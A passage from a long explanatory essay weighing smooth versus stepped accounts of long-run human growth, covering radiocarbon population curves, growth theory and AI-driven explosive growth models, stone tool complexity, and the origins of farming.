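The part of Garfinkel's study that Roodman liked best uses evidence that is independent of McEvedy and Jones. Charcoal, bone and other organic remains contain radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate, so a laboratory can estimate when the plant or animal died. In 1987 the archaeologist John Rick proposed that, other things being equal, more people leave behind more datable material, so the number of dates from each period would track the size of the population.

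Researchers convert each radiocarbon measurement into calendar years. Because the amount of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere has varied, this gives a range of possible years, each with a probability. They add up these probabilities for all the dates from a region, and usually correct for older material having had longer to disappear. The height of the resulting curve, called a summed probability distribution, represents relative population. Palmisano explains that such evidence shows proportional change better than absolute numbers of people.

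Much can go wrong with it:

- Archaeologists choose what to date for reasons unrelated to population. One European database has 184 dates from a single site and only one date each from more than half of its 4,213 sites.
- They use radiocarbon less for recent periods, for which cheaper and more precise methods exist, so the curve falls towards the present even where population rose.
- Irregularities in the conversion to calendar years can create peaks that have nothing to do with people.
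- Adding probabilities hides uncertainty. Ten dates that certainly belong to a given century produce the same height as a hundred dates that each have a one in ten chance of belonging to it.

*A new approach to radiocarbon summarisation* (2025) calls summed radiocarbon curves statistically invalid and potentially highly misleading, and offers a different method for finding when the rate of dates changes. Other researchers try to correct the curves. *A model of long-term population growth* (2024), a study of western Argentina, groups dates by site so that a heavily sampled site does not dominate, and averages 200 simulated curves.

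Christiano worries that the method is unreliable when people change how they live, because they also change what they leave behind, and better statistics cannot fix this. If a farming village produces more charcoal and rubbish per person than a foraging camp, the curve will rise when farming arrives even if the population does not. That would create a false step where population growth should jump under the stepped account.

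Genetic data yield an "effective population size", which reflects genetic diversity more than the number of people, so they can't substitute for population estimates. For humans, the effective size is only around ten thousand. A commenter on Garfinkel's study pointed out that effective size can fall while the population grows, for example when one group wipes out and replaces another.

### Did farmers grow faster?

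*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) uses 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado to estimate how fast a foraging population grew. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, it grew by an average of 0.041% ± 0.003% a year. European societies that were farming or adopting farming grew at the same rate, as did populations on other continents. Zahid and colleagues therefore suggested that climate or human biology held long-term growth near 0.04% a year, a doubling every 1,700 years, whether people foraged or farmed. Bettinger (2016) found the case compelling in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*.

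If this is right, it is a problem for both accounts of history. Hanson's second growth mode begins with farming, but here farming makes no difference to the growth rate. The smooth account predicts an acceleration that should be visible here. At 0.041% a year, a population grows almost 18-fold in 7,000 years, and with Roodman's B of 0.55 its growth rate should have risen nearly fivefold over that time. Instead, a constant rate stayed within a factor of 1.5 of the curve about 90% of the time. A defender of the smooth account can reply that two American states are too small a sample, since the theory concerns everyone who exchanges ideas.

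The rate also calls for caution because Zahid and colleagues calculated it from the seven thousand years in which the curve rises steadily, leaving out the following three thousand, when it levels off and then falls. By the formula they used, correcting for lost material lowers the yearly rate by about 0.012 percentage points, four times the stated margin of error, although they report that their results are not sensitive to the correction. They also treat the match between their rate and one based on published population estimates as an independent check. The check is independent of radiocarbon, but population estimates of that kind contain a good deal of guesswork about steady growth.

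By contrast, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) found in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* that populations grew faster after farming arrived. They studied the share of young people among the skeletons in prehistoric cemeteries, which rises when women have more children. Radiocarbon dates showed the same pattern, and the two measures were correlated. Zahid and colleagues object that cemetery data can be used to estimate births but not the death rate. They calculate that, with the lifespans of modern foragers, a population grows by 0.04% a year at 4.11 births per woman and twice as fast at 4.15. If farming added about two births per woman, as some researchers think, the death rate must have risen soon afterwards, or the population would have exploded.

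Both findings can be true if farming brought a burst of growth that later stagnation cancelled out. Zahid and colleagues found swings lasting a few centuries in which the population grew or shrank more than ten times as fast as its long-term average. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* (2021) found a marked change in growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu about a century after rice farming began there, but warns that rates over so short a period are not comparable with long-term ones. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* (2024) dates the effect of farming later, finding it hard to detect anywhere before the middle of the last 11,700 years. Farming may therefore have caused a burst of growth lasting a few centuries, a lasting rise in growth that began only after thousands of years, or both.

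### Waves and staggered steps

The largest recent study supports the view that populations grew in bursts. In *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024) built population curves for eight regions across six continents. They found waves of growth lasting 365 years on average, among foragers and farmers alike. Within nearly every wave, the growth rate first rose with population and then fell. They attribute the rise to cooperation and new technology and the fall to competition for resources, and argue that the Industrial Revolution was the same process with fossil fuels added.

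The rise and fall of the growth rate within each wave is weaker evidence than claimed. The waves are periods of uninterrupted growth picked out from smoothed curves. Each begins where growth rises above zero and ends where it drops back to zero, so the rate has to rise and fall in between, whatever the cause. The smoothing also averaged over 200 years, more than half the length of a typical wave.

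Their dates for each region's main shift are more useful. The method assumed exactly one shift per region, so it cannot show that there was only one. It put the shift about 10,400 years ago in the Middle East, 6,400 in Europe, 5,700 in East Asia, 4,500 in South America and 2,300 in Australia. If each region stepped up at a different time over those eight thousand years, the world total could still have risen smoothly, so a smooth world curve is no evidence against regional steps.

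The number of steps that appear in a region's record also depends on the resolution of the data. Earlier reconstructions showed one strong phase of growth in Europe between 8,200 and 7,200 years ago. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024) uses finer data and finds two booms separated by stagnation. Even a correct total can mislead, because it may combine a growing group with a shrinking one. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (2025) therefore fits separate curves for foragers and farmers in Denmark, Japan and Iberia. Christiano thinks the most natural source of an apparent step is a small group that grows faster than everyone else for a long time, so that the total speeds up only once that group makes up much of it.

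### What the series can settle

An error in the estimated starting population, such as a factor of two, matters far more over a short period than over a long one.

| Length of period | Resulting error in average yearly growth |
|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.007 percentage points |
| 1,500 years | 0.046 percentage points |
| 200 years | 0.35 percentage points |

Over ten thousand years, the error in the average growth rate is small enough to ignore. Growth of even 0.2% a year would multiply a population almost 500 million times over that period, so a world of one billion people in 1800 would have started with about two people. Average population growth before industry must have been far below the 2.1% a year reached in 1968. Growth therefore certainly sped up enormously, even if the ancient figures are very inaccurate.

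Over 1,500 years, the error in the growth rate is as large as the whole rate that Zahid and colleagues measured, and over two centuries it is several times larger. Distinguishing a smooth acceleration from a few steps requires knowing how growth changed from one such period to the next, and curve fitting cannot recover that from these figures.

The data are better for the last few centuries, and according to Bradshaw (2026), the growth rate rose with population in that period until the 1950s. A long acceleration would produce that rise, but a single transition spread over several centuries would look much the same. Christiano and Garfinkel both rely on arguments from outside the data. Christiano appeals to the simplicity of one rule for all of history. Garfinkel cites economic historians, most of whom describe a break, and cases such as Korea, where the South's economy has for long periods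 grown perhaps ten times as fast as the North's for reasons that have little to do with size.

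## What growth theory says about smooth and sudden acceleration

Economists' theories of growth can show which assumptions about people, ideas and machines lead to a smooth acceleration and which lead to a sudden one. They can't correct the ancient figures, and evidence is needed to tell whether the assumptions hold.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer explains the population hyperbola by the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once, whereas only one farmer at a time can use a plough. Inventing the plough's design takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on the size of the population, then twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them.

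In the simplest version of Kremer's model, which has three parts, the amount of land is fixed. A is the level of technology, p is population and α is a number between 0 and 1.

1. Output = A × p^α. Because land is limited, each extra worker adds less than the one before, so output per person falls as the population grows.
2. In a Malthusian economy, population grows when output per person is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Output per person therefore stays at subsistence, and population keeps pace with technology: growth rate of p = growth rate of A ÷ (1 − α).
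3. Growth rate of A = g × p, where g is each person's inventiveness.

Substituting the third equation into the second gives:

growth rate of population = g × p ÷ (1 − α)

The quantity 1 − α is the share of income that goes to landowners, which Kremer generously puts at about a third. A 1% improvement in technology then supports about 3% more people, who speed up invention by 3%, and this makes the population grow faster. This is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1, and the rule stays the same through the arrival of farming and industry.

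Kremer acknowledges that populous countries have not always been inventive. But ideas cross borders, so the relevant population is everyone within reach of one another's inventions. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire but can draw on at least as many inventors. Poverty may also make people less inventive, so a crowded country may invent less than a richer, sparsely populated one. This matters less over the long run, because income in a Malthusian economy stays near subsistence while the population grows. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with each other and found that those with larger initial populations had faster growth in both technology and population. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the shape of the world growth curve, though few such societies have existed and they differed in many ways besides size.

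The Malthusian half of the model has some support. Ashraf and Galor (2011) found that technology had no statistically significant effect on income per person in the centuries up to 1500.

The equation for technology is more doubtful. In it, each invention raises technology by the same percentage, however advanced technology already is. The economist Charles Jones objected that productivity growth should then have sped up as the population grew after the Second World War, and it did not. Ideas seem to get harder to find. Kremer showed that the loop can still produce superexponential growth if each invention adds a constant amount to technology instead of a constant percentage. The population's growth rate is then proportional to about p^(2/3) instead of p.

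Modern estimates are less favourable than that. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a figure from research on the US economy which implies that a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 0.32%. Call this number r, the return to research. Their condition for hyperbolic growth is:

r + share of income earned by inputs that grow with output > 1

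In a Malthusian economy, people and tools grow with output but land does not, so growth accelerates if r exceeds land's share. With r at 0.32 and a land share of a third, population grows at a nearly constant rate. With a land share of a tenth, which Kremer also considers, B would be about 0.7. The same loop can therefore produce either a long acceleration or something close to Hanson's steady farming era. The outcome depends on numbers that nobody has measured for ancient farmers, and the modern US figure may be a poor guide to them.

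### Why the loop stopped

Populations take generations to grow in response to better technology. When technology improves slowly, population growth keeps up and incomes stay low. As technological progress speeds up, population growth falls behind and incomes rise above subsistence. Kremer also assumes, with good evidence, that beyond a certain income, population growth falls as people get richer. Acceleration therefore eventually raises incomes enough to slow population growth, which ends the acceleration.

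Davidson dates this change to about 1880 in the leading economies. It came later elsewhere, which is why world population growth kept rising until 1968. Once extra output no longer brought extra people, the main input that still grew with output was capital, such as buildings and machines. Capital earned 42% of income in US private business in 2023 (Jones and Tonetti, 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*). Adding r to capital's share gives 0.32 + 0.42 = 0.74, well short of 1.

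An economy in that position can still grow steadily if its research effort keeps expanding. At r = 0.32, productivity growth of 1% a year requires research effort to grow by about 3% a year, or to double every 22 years. Davidson observes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for about eighty years, while income per person in the richest countries grew at a constant rate. The number of researchers cannot keep growing this way indefinitely if population growth keeps slowing, and Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible, as well as explosive growth.

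Roodman notes that hyperbolic growth in output is a special case of textbook growth models in which society reinvests a constant share of output in every input. Labour stopped fitting that description when richer parents began to have fewer children, which explains the recent slowdown better than bad luck does. It also makes Christiano's case for a single rule less simple, because the rule now needs a separate assumption about fertility.

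### Theories with a transition

A broken feedback loop explains why growth stopped accelerating, but not why nineteenth-century growth was repeatedly faster than Roodman's model predicted. Some economists have built theories in which slow changes produce a fairly sudden transition.

*Malthus to Solow* (2002), by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, models an economy with two technologies. The old one needs land, while the new one needs only labour and capital. Both improve at steady rates, the new one faster. No firm uses the new technology until it is productive enough to cover the going price of labour and capital.

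Suppose a worker produces 100 units on the land, while a factory method would yield 20 units and improves by 1% a year. Nobody builds a factory until the method catches up, which takes about 162 years. The new method does not affect output during that time, and growth then begins without any great invention that year. The shift is gradual because each worker who leaves the land makes the remaining farmers more productive, so factories have to improve further to attract them. Once most production has moved to factories, growth settles at the new technology's rate.

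Oded Galor and David Weil, in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), trace the turning point to parents' decisions about how many children to have and how long to school them. A larger population speeds up technological progress, as in Kremer's model. Faster change makes education more valuable, because educated people adapt to new methods more easily. At first parents use their higher incomes partly to raise more children. When education pays well enough, they have fewer children and school them for longer, and those children speed up progress further. A slow rise in population can thus push an economy out of stagnation. The same process later lowers the birth rate, a fall that Kremer's extended model has to assume.

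A minimum scale can also produce a bend. If a canal costs 1,000 a year to run and saves 1 on each load, it loses money at 999 loads and makes money at 1,001. One canal hardly matters to a national economy, but investments can depend on each other. In *Industrialization and the Big Push* (1989), Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny describe factories whose well-paid workers buy the products of other factories, so that factories that might each fail alone could all be profitable together. This gives some support to Garfinkel's suggestion that the causes of industrialisation triggered one another, though it doesn't show that they did. It also weakens Christiano's reply that many separate causes should average out into smooth growth.

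None of these theories implies that another transition is due. In Hansen and Prescott's theory, growth stays constant after the transition unless a third technology is improving but not yet in use. To get warning of another transition, a forecaster would have to measure that technology directly, because it would not affect output until firms adopted it.

### How smooth parts make a bend

A bend can occur even if no one decides to switch. For example, an economy might have an old sector of size 100 that grows by 0.1% a year and a new one of size 1 that grows by 2%, both compounding continuously. Its growth rate is the average of the two sectors' rates, weighted by their sizes.

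| Year | New sector's share | Total output | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 101 | 0.12% |
| 121 | 9% | 124 | 0.27% |
| 242 | 50% | 254 | 1.05% |
| 363 | 91% | 1,570 | 1.8% |

Growth rises by 0.15 percentage points in the first 121 years and by more than five times as much in each of the next two periods. After that, it rises by less than 0.2 points in total, however long the economy lasts. Someone who had only the totals might place a revolution around year 242, although nothing unusual happened in either sector then. A forecaster with data from only the first 242 years might fit a hyperbola to them and wrongly predict an explosion.

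This is Hanson's sum with two terms, and it assumes that the products of one sector can replace those of the other. Growth follows a very different path if people need the two together. Economists measure how easily one product replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which purchases of a product rise, relative to purchases of the other, when its relative price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is below 1, the products are complements.

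If the sizes 100 and 1 are what people initially spend on the old and new sectors, and the elasticity of substitution is one half, the new sector's share of spending falls from 1% to 0.1% over 121 years. Its output grows tenfold relative to the old sector's, but its relative price falls a hundredfold because people have little use for more of it without more of the other. Total growth drifts down from 0.12% towards 0.1% and never accelerates.

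If the fast sector instead starts with about 99% of spending, growth begins near 2% and falls to 1.05% by year 242 and 0.27% by year 363. The slow sector's share of spending rises because it grows more slowly, which is known as Baumol's cost disease. Two sectors that each grow at a steady rate can therefore produce an acceleration, no visible change or a slowdown in overall growth, depending on how easily one sector's output can replace the other's.

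### Machines in place of people

AI could restore the feedback that falling birth rates broke. Davidson argues that if AI systems can replace workers in production and research, more output pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas and more output. Labour would again grow with output, and could grow much faster than the human population ever did. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, with r still at 0.32, inputs that grow with output need to receive only 68% of income for growth to become hyperbolic. If AI could do all human work, growth would be hyperbolic unless land and other natural resources received nearly a third of income.

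Diminishing returns to research are therefore not enough to rule out explosive growth, which Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu all define as more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that it could happen even if technology stopped improving, because the number of AI workers could grow so fast. In their model, this requires an AI worker to cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves. They use hardware prices and an estimate of the brain's computing power to put the cost at about $15,000. At that cost, explosive growth requires a savings rate of 20%, which is about what Western countries have historically saved. But the estimate assumes that software is as efficient as the brain and that AI is as productive as the average US worker, and most of the dispute is about these assumptions.

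Trammell and Korinek conclude from a review of growth models that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate on its own. Automating research would speed up that increase but might not cause it alone.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ask what happens if AI does only some of the work in each sector. In their model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

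Extra AI labour produces better software, better chips and more money for chips, and these produce further AI labour. If each unit of AI labour eventually yields another half unit, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 units. If each unit yields nine tenths of a unit, the total is 10, and if it yields a whole unit, the total has no limit. Automation raises this yield, so its early steps add little to the total and each further step adds more than the last.

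*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, finds that the long-run growth rate doubles when AI does just 8% of tasks in every sector, and that growth becomes explosive at 13%. Tasks in chip research count several times as much toward these thresholds as tasks in producing final goods, because returns to research have diminished much less in hardware.

Crossing the threshold need not cause sudden acceleration. An economy that grows hyperbolically, at 4% a year now and with B at only 0.05, would take 500 years to reach infinite output. Stronger feedback shortens this time. In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, which here means only that the model's output reaches infinity.

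These low thresholds come from a version of the model in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, so more of one task can always make up for a shortage of another. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this version leaves out bottlenecks.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti assume the opposite. They set the elasticity at 0.3, so every task is a weak link and the scarcest ones limit output. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share S of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by:

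(1 ÷ (1 − S))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Perfecting it would raise output by less than 1% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 2% at one half. Perfecting all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by about 18%. That second result depends heavily on the elasticity: the gain is 50% at one half, and at three quarters output more than triples.

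In their model of growth over time, machines also automate research, so better machines produce ideas that lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have in US business generally, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In this faster case, the economy is already growing at 4.2% when the simulation starts in 2020, about twice the intended starting rate, so the case is better read as an extreme than as a forecast.

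The history behind these projections combines careful accounting with guesswork. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US business would have had 87% less productivity growth since 1950 if the set of automated tasks had not changed. Machines have improved quickly, but most of the benefit came from using them for more tasks. However, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when. If its estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, the minimum gap between how much machines and workers improve each year shrinks from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

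The two sides agree more than their headline results suggest. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter, but find that automating new tasks fast enough can overcome them. Jones and Tonetti find that growth eventually explodes if AI can automate every task. The dispute is mostly about how long it will take to automate the last tasks, such as rewiring an old building or calming a patient with dementia at night. If 5% of the economy could never be automated, perfecting everything else would raise output less than fourfold at their elasticity. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work.

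Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying its dangers, because growth requires improving nearly every link while an attacker needs to break only one. A slow response in GDP would therefore be poor evidence that AI was still harmless.

### How long each round takes

Most of these models treat feedback as continuous, as if each improvement immediately began to produce the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that an AI system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

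If the generation time never falls below some minimum, capability cannot become infinite by any finite date, however large each improvement is, because only finitely many generations fit into a finite period and each adds a finite amount. Capability can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers and so work twice as fast on the next doubling. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, as in Alexander's imaginary world.

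A lower limit on generation time prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose that capability doubles each round, the first round takes twelve months, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a limit, capability becomes infinite after ten years. If no round can take less than a month, the rounds stop getting shorter after the 24th, a little over nine years from the start. Capability then doubles every month, which is extremely fast but still exponential growth.

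Ord thinks it quite plausible that growth will proceed at human speed, accelerate for a period, continue steadily at machine speed, and finally plateau. This sequence closely resembles a change from one of Hanson's growth modes to another, but it arises from the kind of feedback loop that smooth accounts rely on. The same mechanism can therefore look like a hyperbola while it is under way and like a step in hindsight.

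Generation times vary widely. Redesigning the software tools around an AI model may take seconds, while developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The two chip loops have the higher odds, but they depend on factories and physical equipment, so they may well be the slowest.

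Research may also be hard to divide among more researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it adds, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. The standard models allow such a doubling, because in them enough research effort can produce any speed of progress. In Trammell's model, the ability to divide up research and recombine the results is a technology that must improve too. If it improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the standard results hold. If it lags somewhat, a growth explosion comes later. If it lags further, automation may raise the growth rate once without starting a lasting acceleration.

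### Telling the paths apart

It will be hard to tell from a few years of data which of these models is right. In their slower case, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which AI eventually automates everything with one in which 3% of tasks always need people. Growth explodes in the first and fades in the second, but the two paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years. Small errors also matter when their measure of feedback is near 1, the threshold above which growth explodes. The measure is 0.95 in the slower case and 2.06 in the faster one.

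Rising growth rates are also not enough to show that growth is hyperbolic. Suppose an AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under many of the standard models, this would be the start of a hyperbola, but Ord shows that the growth rate could keep rising by ten percentage points a month forever without the capability reaching infinity on any date. He suggests asking AI companies to report their generation times, since a loop that has stopped getting shorter cannot lead to a singularity. Trammell proposes giving the same research problem to increasingly large groups of AI agents for a fixed period, to find the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

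## Archaeological evidence on toolmaking and the start of farming

Under growth theory, several kinds of history can produce the same curve, and the population figures that might distinguish them are poor for the distant past. But archaeologists can often date when people began to make a tool or grow a crop, even where the population is unknown. If progress came in steps, many new practices should appear together after long periods with little change.

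### Counting the steps in stone tools

The record of stone tools goes back 3.3 million years. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, used it to look for the start of cumulative culture, meaning skills and knowledge that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. They counted the steps needed to make tools of different ages and compared the counts with how many steps are possible without cumulative culture.

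*The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022), a doctoral thesis containing an earlier version of the study, explains the method. Paige read published descriptions of 56 toolmaking sequences and recorded which steps each one included from a list of 33, such as heating a stone so that it flakes better or grinding an edge. Making a 2.6-million-year-old flake from Ethiopia took three steps: the toolmaker held a stone in one hand, hit it with another stone, and turned it to hit it again. The longest sequence, for blades made in Finland about 10,000 years ago, took 19 steps.

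The thesis uses two baselines for how complex toolmaking can be without cumulative culture. Chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo make brush-tipped probes for catching termites in up to six steps, which include splitting a stem and fraying its end with their teeth. In an experiment by the archaeologists Moore and Perston, people struck flakes from randomly chosen points on a stone, with no plan for its final shape. Some of the results resembled handaxes, and the most complex took five steps. The 2024 study added tests with inexperienced human toolmakers, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), and put the whole baseline at one to six steps.

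Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* reports that tools from before 1.8 million years ago took only 2 to 4 steps to make. Tools from then until 600,000 years ago took 4 to 7 steps, so a few slightly exceeded the baseline. Later tools took 5 to 18 steps, and Paige and Perreault conclude that people's ancestors relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago.

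That date depends on how much more complex than the baseline a tool has to be. In the thesis, Paige chose 1.8 million years ago because toolmakers at Nyabusosi, in Uganda, were using seven steps by then, one more than the chimpanzees. The later study uses the date when tools became significantly more complex than the baseline, which is 600,000 years ago, or 1.2 million years later.

The counts are also rough. Fraying a stem and preparing the edge of a stone each count as one step, although one may be much harder to learn than the other. The random-flaking experiment assumed that people could already strike a stone skilfully, a skill they may need to learn from others. Paige counted every step that appears in a set of finds, even if the steps belonged to different tools. A layer of waste left by several groups over many generations could therefore score higher than anything one person made.

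The thesis found no clear jump when modern humans appeared. Neanderthal sequences had 9 to 13 steps, and modern human sequences from before 12,000 years ago had 7 to 15. With only six Neanderthal sequences and eleven modern human ones, it could easily have missed a moderate difference. But the overlap suggests the two species shared the ability to build on earlier techniques and perhaps inherited it from a common ancestor.

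### How gaps in the record create and hide jumps

Paige also looked for a date when complexity began to increase faster. In the model, the highest number of steps reached so far rises at one rate until some date and at another rate afterwards. The most likely dates were between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago.

But 44 of the 56 sequences come from the last 770,000 years, a period with about twelve times as many sequences per million years as the one before it. When Paige thinned out the later sequences to match the earlier density and allowed for errors in dates and counts, the range for the date of the change stretched from 3.39 million years ago to the present, almost the whole record. The method also can't show that a change took place, because it assumes exactly one.

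Uneven sample sizes can create an apparent jump. Suppose that one site in twenty has always contained a ten-step tool. A sample of 12 early sites then has a 46% chance of including at least one, while a sample of 44 later sites has a 90% chance. There is nearly an even chance that such tools turn up only in the later sample, even though toolmaking never changed. The highest value in a sample tends to rise with sample size. The median is less affected, and it doubled from five steps before 800,000 years ago to ten in the period that followed. Typical stone tools therefore probably did become more complex, even if the date and suddenness of the change are uncertain. In the last 12,000 years, which include the whole history of farming, the median rose only to 11.5.

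Materials that rot cause a different kind of error, because the oldest surviving wooden tools may be younger than woodworking itself. The oldest wooden spears come from waterlogged sites in northern Europe, where a lack of oxygen preserved them, and Paige thinks no waterlogged sites of that age survive in Africa. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures may have required cumulative culture more than 600,000 years ago without leaving any trace.

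Even for stone, the oldest known example is unlikely to be the first. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, estimates starting dates from the spacing of the oldest finds. If those finds are far apart in time, the true start was probably well before the earliest one. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, are 3.3 million years old, but the method puts the start of toolmaking at 3.89 million. Key warns that such estimates look more precise than the dates they are based on. If this one is right, the known finds miss the first 590,000 years of toolmaking, which is about as long as the time since Paige and Perreault's date for cumulative culture.

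A long gap between finds could also mean that people lost a skill and later reinvented it. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested this with dated African sites from the Oldowan, the earliest widespread toolmaking tradition. They found no gap long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make stone tools. This makes a single continuous tradition more plausible, though toolmaking could have continued without improving.

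Gaps in the evidence can also hide real jumps. If a layer of soil took 10,000 years to build up, old and new tools lie mixed together in it, and a change that took one generation looks gradual. The categories that archaeologists use for toolmaking traditions have the opposite effect. Paige notes that some cover more than a million years and hide a good deal of variety, which makes toolmaking seem to stay the same within each category and change abruptly between categories.

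### The "human revolution"

Many archaeologists once thought that people suddenly began to make art, bone tools and fine stone blades about 50,000 years ago, long after modern human bodies had evolved. In this account, the change came perhaps because a change in the brain had made language possible. If so, human culture went through a step with a biological cause, and nobody could have predicted it from earlier trends.

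McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argued that archaeologists had mistaken the European record for the history of the species. Many of the supposedly new practices appear in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier. They include:

- blades, very small stone tools and bone tools
- specialised hunting and the use of fish and other aquatic foods
- long-distance trade
- pigments, art and decoration

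These practices appear at sites far apart in space and time, rather than all together. McBrearty and Brooks concluded that people in Africa gradually developed modern behaviour and later carried it to other continents. Three later studies in *Science*, summarised in The Conversation, dated advanced techniques in Africa even earlier.

These early African finds are strong evidence against a sudden beginning 50,000 years ago. Patchy preservation can make a practice look younger than it is but not older, so a well-dated bone tool from before the supposed revolution counts against it however many other tools have rotted. The range of dates is weaker evidence for a gradual beginning. If people all over Africa had adopted a whole set of practices at once, say 200,000 years ago, the oldest surviving examples would still differ in age from region to region.

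Defenders of a late revolution can reply that the early finds are too few or too doubtful. One defender, in a passage reproduced in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, accepts evidence of early art only if it consists of large numbers of clearly patterned objects from sealed layers. This guards against mistaking natural scratches for decoration. But most practices start out rare, and a rule that counts them only once they are common will make their beginning look later and more sudden than it was.

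A similar dispute concerns art in perishable materials. Stibbard-Hawkes quotes the archaeologist Steven Mithen, who thinks it unlikely that people made tattoos, ice carvings and sand paintings without also carving bone and stone. Archaeologists can't test this assumption about human behavior by digging, because the perishable art would not have survived.

Evidence from outside Africa also counts against a sudden change. Kadowaki, Wakano and colleagues (2024), in *Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity*, measured how much cutting edge a given amount of stone yielded for toolmakers in southern Jordan. The yield rose, but later than the cultural transition usually associated with the increase. Discover's *Stone Tools Question the Evolution of Ancient Human Culture and Technology* presents this as a sign that culture changed gradually after people had begun to spread across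 Eurasia.

Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African evidence region by region and found that innovations appeared at different times in different places and lasted for different periods. In between were long stretches in which little changed and new techniques did not build on older ones. This pattern fits neither a sudden revolution nor a gradual build-up across the continent. Scerri and Will attribute it mainly to population size and contact between populations, not to a change in the brain. They think it took many thousands of years before there were enough connected people for culture to keep accumulating.

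This finding is compatible with a date of 600,000 years ago for cumulative culture, because people may be able to make tools that nobody could invent alone and still go thousands of years without improving them. If sustained accumulation depends on the number of people in contact, as in Kremer's theory of growth, a small group that loses contact with its neighbours may stop improving its tools or lose some of its skills. Such stops and starts could still add up to a smooth world total, as with the regional population curves.

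### Several beginnings of farming

The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe popularised the phrase "Neolithic (New Stone Age) Revolution" in the 1930s, modelling it on the Industrial Revolution. People started farming independently in around ten regions, whereas the comparison suggests a rapid change in a few inventive places. The exact number depends on whether neighbouring regions count separately.

People in the Fertile Crescent, which runs from Israel and Jordan through Syria and southern Turkey to western Iran, were cultivating cereals by roughly 11,500 years ago. People in China and Mexico began cultivating plants roughly 10,000 to 9,000 years ago, and people in New Guinea were doing so by about 7,000 years ago. Farming began in eastern North America and sub-Saharan Africa around 5,000 years ago.

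Farming began separately in many places, so it did not depend on one lucky invention. These beginnings all fall within about 6,500 years, which is hundreds of generations but only about 2% of the roughly 300,000 years that modern humans have existed. On that scale they are almost simultaneous, which suggests that something common to all regions had changed. The change could have been a new climate that suddenly made farming possible, which would fit a stepped account of progress, or knowledge and population that had been growing everywhere, which would fit a smooth one.

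### From wild wheat to domesticated wheat

Foragers were gathering wild wheat and barley by the Sea of Galilee about 23,000 years ago. Wild wheat is awkward to harvest because its ears break apart when they ripen and the grains fall to the ground. In domesticated wheat, the ears stay whole until someone threshes them. Archaeologists can tell the two apart from charred fragments of the ear, which have a smooth scar if the wheat was wild and broke apart by itself, and a torn scar if it was domesticated.

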